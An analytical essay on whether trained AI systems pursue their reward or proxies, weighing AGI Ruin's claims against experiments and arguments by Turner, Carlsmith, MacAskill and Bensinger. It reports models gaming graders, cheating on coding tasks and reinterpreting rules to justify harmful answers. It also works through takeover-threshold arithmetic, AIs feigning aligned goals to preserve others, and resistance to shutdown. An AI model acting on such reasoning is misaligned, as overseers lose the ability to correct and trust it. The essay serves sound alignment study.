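These experiments don't show why a model sides with a grader. It might seek approval for its own sake, or it might have another goal and seek approval to avoid being changed, like the robot that visited corner A so it could later go to corner B. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking.

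One critic, discussing the toy environment, argued that the results supported the first explanation. He thought a model with a long-term plan would not reveal itself over an odd or even number, because developers can easily find and remove such obvious misbehaviour, so only a model that cared about its score on the present task would misbehave this way.

One of the researchers answered that nobody could tell. Until then, the model's developers had trained it only for ability, so it had never had a reason to hide bad behaviour. It might also have reasoned, correctly, that they would not pay to retrain it because of one silly answer. A model that first sought reward as a means to something else might later seek it so automatically that its reasoning no longer mentioned the original purpose. He could find support for almost any interpretation in the model's long and tangled reasoning.

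The critic's argument is sound for a careful schemer, since the behavioural selection model also implies that an agent seeking influence after release should avoid tricks that might lead developers to discard it. The argument is less persuasive for a model that reasons badly about its own situation, as this one often did. The critic and the researcher also disagreed about how much safety training had achieved. The released o3 followed the hints less often but still cheated on some real tasks, and the researcher thought it behaved better in this environment partly because it recognised the test.

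### Teaching a model to exploit its grader

Researchers have also created a reward-seeker on purpose. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic invented 52 biases for a reward model, a trained system that scores another model's answers in place of a person. One was a bias toward giving recipes higher scores if they included chocolate, even where it didn't belong. They trained a language model on synthetic documents describing the biases, and then trained it to exploit most of them. The model also exploited the remaining biases, which had appeared only in the documents.

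A collection of habits about chocolate and the like would not have produced this behavior. The model seems to have learned something more general, roughly "do what reward models like", and to have used its knowledge to work out what that involved. The experimenters intended this result, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary training would produce it. But it shows that gradient descent can connect a language model's choices to an idea of its score, and that the connection can extend to cases that training never rewarded. Four teams then tried to discover the hidden objective. Three succeeded, and the fourth had no access to the model's parameters or training data.

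Models can also learn something narrower. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b models to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They then used reinforcement learning to reward them for breaking the rules. In coding tasks that rewarded cheating, the models learned to cheat despite the constitution. Adding rewards for following the constitution did not reduce the cheating.

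The cheating did not carry over fully to a different kind of task. On short writing tasks whose prompts openly describe a foolish scoring rule, such as grading a thank-you note by how many times it uses words like "grateful", the models with a constitution still cheated less than the original gpt-oss-20b. A model that sought reward in every situation would have taken this easy reward. The result fits Turner's prediction better, because training had strengthened cheating mainly in the kind of situation where it had been rewarded.

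Khursheed and colleagues also rewarded answers to harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 120 steps, the models with a constitution gave harmful answers about as often as the model without one. In their reasoning, the models with a constitution argued in 92% of their harmful answers that the rules did not apply, for example because a homemade knife was only a small weapon, compared with 34% for the model without one. Reward had changed the models' behavior, and they interpreted the rules to fit it. In a case like this, a model's stated reasons are a poor guide to whether it is pursuing reward.

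### What this does to item 16

These experiments concern reward, not the loss on predicting text. Item 16 of *AGI Ruin* denies that training makes a system pursue its own loss, and how far the experiments count against that claim depends on what the models had learned.

If the models had only a habit of reasoning about graders, item 16 would still hold, because the habit would be one more adaptation that stayed because it went along with high scores. Much of the metagaming evidence fits this description, particularly the survey task, in which the reasoning changed a great deal and the behaviour hardly at all. The results on honesty do not fit it. Changing the late checkpoint's belief about the grader changed whether it kept its promise, just as turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature it maintains. In that task, at least, the checkpoint was pursuing what it believed the grader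 wanted.

"What the grader wants" is still a proxy for reward. It correlates with reward during training but can diverge from it elsewhere, for instance when the model infers a grader that does not exist or misjudges a real one. Yudkowsky would therefore be right to say that the model has not acquired the exact loss.

But this proxy is much closer to the score than a taste for sugar is to inclusive fitness. A model that pursues what the grader wants adjusts as soon as it believes the grader wants something different, whereas the taste for sugar did not adjust when people invented sweeteners. The human equivalent would be a person who regularly asked what natural selection currently favours and then did it. Yudkowsky's argument relies on people not living like this. The late o3 checkpoint is therefore evidence against using humans to predict how far a language model's goal will be from its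 reward. It counts against the claim that systems by default end up with goals unrelated to their score, and even more against the claim that they practically always do. Because it comes from one training run, and the effect was weak in some tasks, it should lower confidence in those claims but does not settle them.

The growing gap in o3 also favours the first of two explanations of the human case. The first is that humans failed to acquire inclusive fitness as a goal because their ancestors had no concept of it, in which case a system that has a concept of its score should be more likely to pursue it. The second is that any search with limited resources settles on shallow proxies, in which case having the concept should make little difference. The gap also fits the earlier suggestion that one general goal becomes more efficient than many separate proxies as the tasks become more varied,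 although nobody has tested this by training the same model on narrower and broader sets of tasks.

The most direct evidence against item 16 would be a model that pursued reward itself, meaning the number that the training code uses to change its parameters. The false documents do not rule this out, because a model misled by them could still be pursuing reward. A variation on the same method could distinguish the pursuit of reward from the pursuit of the grader's approval. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that the grader's verdict is used in its training, and another that the verdict is saved to a file nobody reads. In the second case, a model that pursued reward, whether for its own sake or to protect another goal, would stop trying to please the grader, while a model that pursued approval would continue. Højmark and colleagues did not try this, and their definition of reward-seeking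 deliberately includes seeking the approval of graders whose verdicts never change the model.

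## When a mismatched goal is dangerous

A system's goal can differ from its loss without causing harm. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin only missed some points, and few people regret that humans want things other than inclusive fitness. Yudkowsky relies on two more claims to argue that a mismatch would lead to catastrophe, and he states them before the numbered items in the version of *AGI Ruin* on MIRI's website. Orthogonality is the claim that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so greater intelligence does not make a system kind. Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with very different goals have the same reasons to gather resources, improve themselves and hide their intentions until nobody can stop them. For example, an AI that wanted only paperclips could kill people to use their atoms, even if it had nothing against them.

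A mismatched goal therefore leads to catastrophe if three conditions hold:

- The outcome the system likes best leaves no room for people.
- The system cares enough about that outcome, over a long enough period, to find seizing power worthwhile.
- It has a good chance of succeeding.

Yudkowsky writes that he would settle for a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He therefore has to show more than that a system's goal will be slightly wrong. He has to show either that slight errors become fatal or that the errors will be larger.

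### Proxies or reward

*AGI Ruin* argues that a trained system would be dangerous whether it pursued proxies for its reward or the reward itself. If it pursues proxies, as item 16 claims, new abilities will give it ways to satisfy them that its developers never wanted, just as contraception let humans have sex without reproducing. In items 18 to 20, Yudkowsky argues that a system pursuing its reward would be deadly too.

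Item 18 is about how a person's approval reaches the system. The system acts, the action changes something in the world, and a person looks at the result and enters a score. The developers care about the change in the world, but the reward is only the score. The system can raise the score by doing better work, by deceiving the person, or by replacing the person with something that always enters full marks.

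Item 19 extends this to everything a system senses. Nobody knows of a test on a webcam's picture that only a safe world could pass, because a system with enough control could put whatever passes the test in front of the camera. Yudkowsky stresses that this is a fact about the world, so it applies to any system that optimises the picture, whatever method produced the system.

In item 20 he adds that human raters make predictable mistakes even when nobody interferes with them. A random answer would seldom benefit from such a mistake, but a system that searches for the highest score will favor answers that raters score too generously.

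None of this depends on item 16. Item 18 explicitly covers a system that has fully adopted reward as its goal, so evidence that models attend to reward, such as the o3 results, weakens item 16 but doesn't show that the models are safer.

How dangerous a reward-seeker is depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose a system gets a reward of 0.9 a day for honest work and would continue for another 100 days. It could instead try to seize control of its reward, which would bring 1 a day for 10,000 days if the attempt succeeded and nothing if it failed. A system that maximizes its total future reward compares 90 with 10,000, so it would make the attempt at any chance of success above 0.9%. If it maximized only today's reward, it would compare 0.9 with 1 and need a chance above 90%.

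*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers reward-seekers with modest wants. If an AI wants a grader to give its behaviour a high score, developers can provide that score without changing the released model's parameters. The essay recommends doing this as long as nobody has caught the AI behaving dangerously and it doesn't make the AI much less useful or more ambitious. This is a reasonable answer to items 18 to 20 for a system that wants a good score on the present task. It would not work for the system Yudkowsky describes, which wants permanent control of the reward button. The experiments on o3 used mostly short tasks and do not show which of these two systems o3 was more like.

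The two-sided argument also leaves out the possibility that the trained system pursues something its developers wanted, rather than its reward or a harmful proxy.

### A loss as a tool

Alex Turner thinks developers should have aimed for this third possibility all along. Many alignment researchers divide their problem into outer alignment, which means finding a loss that expresses what people want, and inner alignment, which means getting the system to adopt that loss as its goal. Turner argues in an essay that this division makes a hard problem harder, because human values do not convert naturally into a loss and systems do not naturally adopt a loss as their goal. He thinks developers should decide how they want the system to think, then choose whatever loss will produce that thinking.

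In his example, a trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs starts by giving it a treat whenever it lifts its front paws. The trainer doesn't care about lifted paws, and would be disappointed if the dog learned to value them above everything else. The treat is useful because of how it changes the dog. On this view, a difference between a system's goal and its loss function is not a fault, and could be what the developers intended.

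Turner also asks what a loss "perfectly aligned" with writing good novels would be. It might mean that only a system which has written a good novel can get a low loss, that a perfect minimiser in some idealised version of training would write good novels, or that training an actual network on this loss produces one that writes them. The developers need only the last of these, and they might achieve it with a loss that does not measure quality, such as the error in predicting the text of existing books.

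He accepts that a system which mainly valued its reward would be bad, since it would not value people. But he does not think this counts against using rewards in training, because nobody has to build a system that maximises them. He replies to item 19 that nobody knows how to make a system care about its sense data or its reward either. That reply is weaker now, because the late o3 checkpoint came to act on what it believed a grader wanted, although its developers were only trying to improve its abilities.

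Turner argues that a difference between a system's goal and its loss does not by itself mean that training has failed. Developers cannot use his argument to predict what goal a system will get, and he calls the chance that training will instil unwanted values the main difficulty. He and Yudkowsky agree more than their language suggests, because both deny that anyone can infer a system's goal from its loss. A dog trainer can reward a lifted paw as a step towards another behaviour because people have trained dogs for thousands of years and know roughly what comes next. Developers of neural networks have much less experience of this kind.

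Turner gives one reason to expect good values to last. Suppose developers want an AI to care about bananas, and early in training it does. If later training changed this goal, there would be fewer bananas, so the AI has a reason to steer its own training to preserve the goal. He offers this against Yudkowsky's claim that abilities carry over further than alignment, though he admits that it is not a conclusive case for safety. But an AI with the wrong goal would have the same reason to preserve it. If it cared about fruit in general, it might pretend to care about bananas until it no longer had to.

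### How much goodness is enough

Soares denies that an AI getting its goal partly right would be enough for people to live well. He claims that if an AI valued goodness only in the way that humans value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. He imagines an AI inventing "goodness-condoms", which would let it enjoy whatever it liked about goodness without producing the real thing. He adds that even if natural selection had wanted people to spread their genes, people would not feel obliged to obey, and an AI might regard human wishes in the same way.

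Whether partial concern for people would be worth anything depends on the form it takes. Suppose an AI divides all its resources between human welfare and something else, to which it gives weights of 0.4 and 0.6. If it values the hundredth unit of each as much as the first, every unit counts for more when spent on the other thing, and human welfare gets nothing. If returns diminish, so that the AI maximises

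0.4 × ln h + 0.6 × ln s,

where h is the share for human welfare and s the share for the other thing, human welfare gets 40%. Even with a weight of 0.01 it would get 1%, and 1% of all the resources a superintelligence could reach would support a very large number of people.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts the broad conclusion that a system that optimises extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term values would leave a world of roughly no value to humans, but he thinks nobody has yet worked out the argument rigorously. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares support it partly with a footnote about linear functions, which describe the case where human welfare gets nothing. The standard version of the argument also implies that if two humans had slightly different values, either would ruin the future for the other if given enough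 power. Carlsmith does not regard this as a refutation, because AIs may differ from people far more than people differ from each other.

Yudkowsky no longer puts much weight on near misses. In a comment that Rob Bensinger of MIRI quotes in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that present technology is too crude to produce an AI that cares about love and happiness but forgets music. He expects an AI to get some parts of the goal roughly right on the training distribution, but he expects the outcome that best satisfies those parts elsewhere to be far from what anyone hoped for. In the example above, the 40% would go to something that resembled human welfare only during training.

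A reader of Soares's essay fairly challenged the comparison by pointing out that if humans settle the galaxy, they will have spread their genes far more widely than any other animal, even though they were pursuing other things. But this would happen because nearly everything humans value requires more humans, who carry genes. People would benefit from an AI's goals only if those goals depended on people in a similar way, and many goals would not.

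### Whether the system would try to seize power

An AI with a terrible favourite outcome is harmless if it never tries to bring that outcome about. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system with many drives will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always have a use for more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that wanting more of something is only one consideration. The system might also be content with what it can get honestly, dislike the methods that a takeover requires, or fear what would happen if it failed. An insatiable drive is enough to make a system attempt a takeover only if the system sees almost no downside to trying.

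He is more worried that companies will make AIs ambitious on purpose, because customers will want systems that can pursue a result such as profit for years. But a goal for the next ten years gives an AI less reason to conquer the world than a goal for all future time. A system might also pursue profit only because someone told it to, in which case it could obey an instruction to stop.

When Carlsmith published the essay in November 2025, he had seen no convincing case of an AI going rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal. The misbehaving systems he knew of were mostly trying to do something recognisable, such as finish their task. One commenter replied that a reward-maximising system would also behave well while it could not escape its developers' control, so good behaviour before then is weak evidence of what it will do afterwards.

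The philosopher Will MacAskill made a related objection in his review of the book. He grants that evolution illustrates how training can fail to produce what it selects for, but thinks we can learn little from it about how hard alignment will be. Developers can test an AI in deliberately difficult environments, whereas natural selection never tested humans in unfamiliar ones. They can also train an AI not to want power, a desire that natural selection often favoured. Max Harms, although he works at MIRI, agrees in *Max Harms's Shortform* that the comparison is of limited value. MacAskill also distinguishes imperfect alignment, which is common in present systems, from catastrophic misalignment, which would lead an AI to attempt a takeover. According to Bensinger, MacAskill suggests that even a superintelligent paperclip maximiser might be safe if it disliked risk and kept its promises, because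 people could make a deal with it.

Suppose people offer an AI a quarter of all resources if it leaves humans in control. A successful takeover would give it all resources, and a failed one would leave it with nothing. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it will prefer a takeover once the chance of success passes 25%. If it dislikes risk and values resources by their square root, the offer is worth 0.5 and all resources are worth 1, so it will prefer a takeover only once the chance of success passes 50%.

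Bensinger replies that leaving humans in control is risky too, since they might build another AI that is less cautious. If the first AI saw a 40% chance of losing everything this way, the offer would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the threshold would fall to 30%. If a takeover were 99% likely to succeed, the AI would prefer it in all three cases. Bensinger also expects that AIs will not value promises for their own sake, so they will have no reason to keep one once they have the power to break it. This prediction about what training instils is as uncertain as others of its kind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill says that the character developers aim for may affect whether a misaligned AI seeks deals or power.

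MacAskill hopes that people can use each generation of AI to help align a slightly stronger one. Bensinger compares this to a ruler who thinks his general can never stage a coup because the army grows by only one soldier a day. Even an army growing that slowly eventually becomes large enough for a coup to succeed, and tests of the general before then may not predict what he will do. The comparison shows why gradual progress does not guarantee safety, though it does not establish that the general will rebel. In his reply to Bensinger, MacAskill puts the risk from AI between 1% and 10% and asks how anyone can be so confident that all present work, even with help from AI, will be insufficient.

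### Systems that accept correction

In item 24, Yudkowsky distinguishes two aims for alignment. The first is a "Sovereign", an AI that wants exactly what people would want if they had thought it through, so people can let it act with no way to stop it. The second is a corrigible AI, which wants something different but still lets people correct it or shut it down. He thinks both are out of reach, but that the second is somewhat less hopeless.

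If Soares is right about extreme optimisation, a sovereign AI's goal would have to match what people want almost exactly, because nobody could repair an error afterwards. Carlsmith agrees that present methods cannot achieve this and does not think anyone should attempt it. He instead wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power. He argues that the book mostly shows that an AI's motives will generalise imperfectly, but that it needed to show that they will fail catastrophically in the situations the AI will actually meet.

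Carlsmith illustrates this with an AI that values "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Two honest people would also disagree about some strange cases, and people wouldn't conclude from this that one of them was dishonest. Carlsmith compares an AI's use of such a concept to recognising unusual pictures of cats, which image classifiers do fairly well even though they don't see cats quite as humans do. Producing the most cat-like picture possible would require a much more accurate concept. A sovereign would have to do something similar with human values, whereas a corrigible AI mainly has to recognise forbidden actions.

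The distinction is useful, but a concept that only rules out actions can also fail when the rest of the system searches for actions it doesn't rule out. Suppose that schmonesty wrongly permits one harmful plan in 1,000, and that its errors on different plans are independent.

| Harmful plans open to the system | Chance that schmonesty permits at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

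A slightly mismatched goal is tolerable in a system with few dangerous options, but it gives almost no protection in a system that can search through thousands. Carlsmith points out that this problem would remain even if the AI had a perfect concept of honesty, because it might find a way to take over without lying. He therefore wants developers to limit what an AI is able to do as well as what it is willing to do. Giving honesty absolute priority would not solve the problem either, because an AI that cared about nothing else until it was certain of avoiding every lie might never finish any work.

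In item 23, Yudkowsky objects that accepting correction conflicts with pursuing almost any goal, since a system cannot fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off. He reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but would not try to cause the shutdown. In item 24, he compares training a system to accept correction to teaching it arithmetic and then insisting that 222 + 222 is 555. The system might learn the exception for familiar problems, but the exception would conflict with everything else it had learned about addition.

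Carlsmith suspects that this research concentrated too much on agents that maximise one fixed quantity over time. An AI that tried to follow as many instructions as possible over its whole existence would resist being switched off, because it could follow none afterwards. He proposes an AI that checks only whether its present action follows its instructions. It would shut down when instructed, regardless of the effect on its future obedience. Some commenters doubted that training would make such a rule part of how the system plans. One expected the rule to remain an outer constraint that a clever planner would work around, and argued that "corrigible" originally described a system without this conflict between its planning and its constraints.

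A corrigible system can have quite inaccurate ideas about what people value, but it must still accept correction the first time it could successfully refuse. Developers can make that first time less different from the situations before it. Carlsmith suggests increasing an AI's abilities only where it has no opportunity to seize power, then testing it thoroughly at its new level before giving it riskier work. Developers could also check a random sample of that work, so that the AI could not tell which tasks they would check. He thinks this might be enough for systems of intermediate ability, which could then help with alignment research. He still finds relying on strange and poorly understood motives "extremely scary", and wants that research to find another way to build superintelligence.
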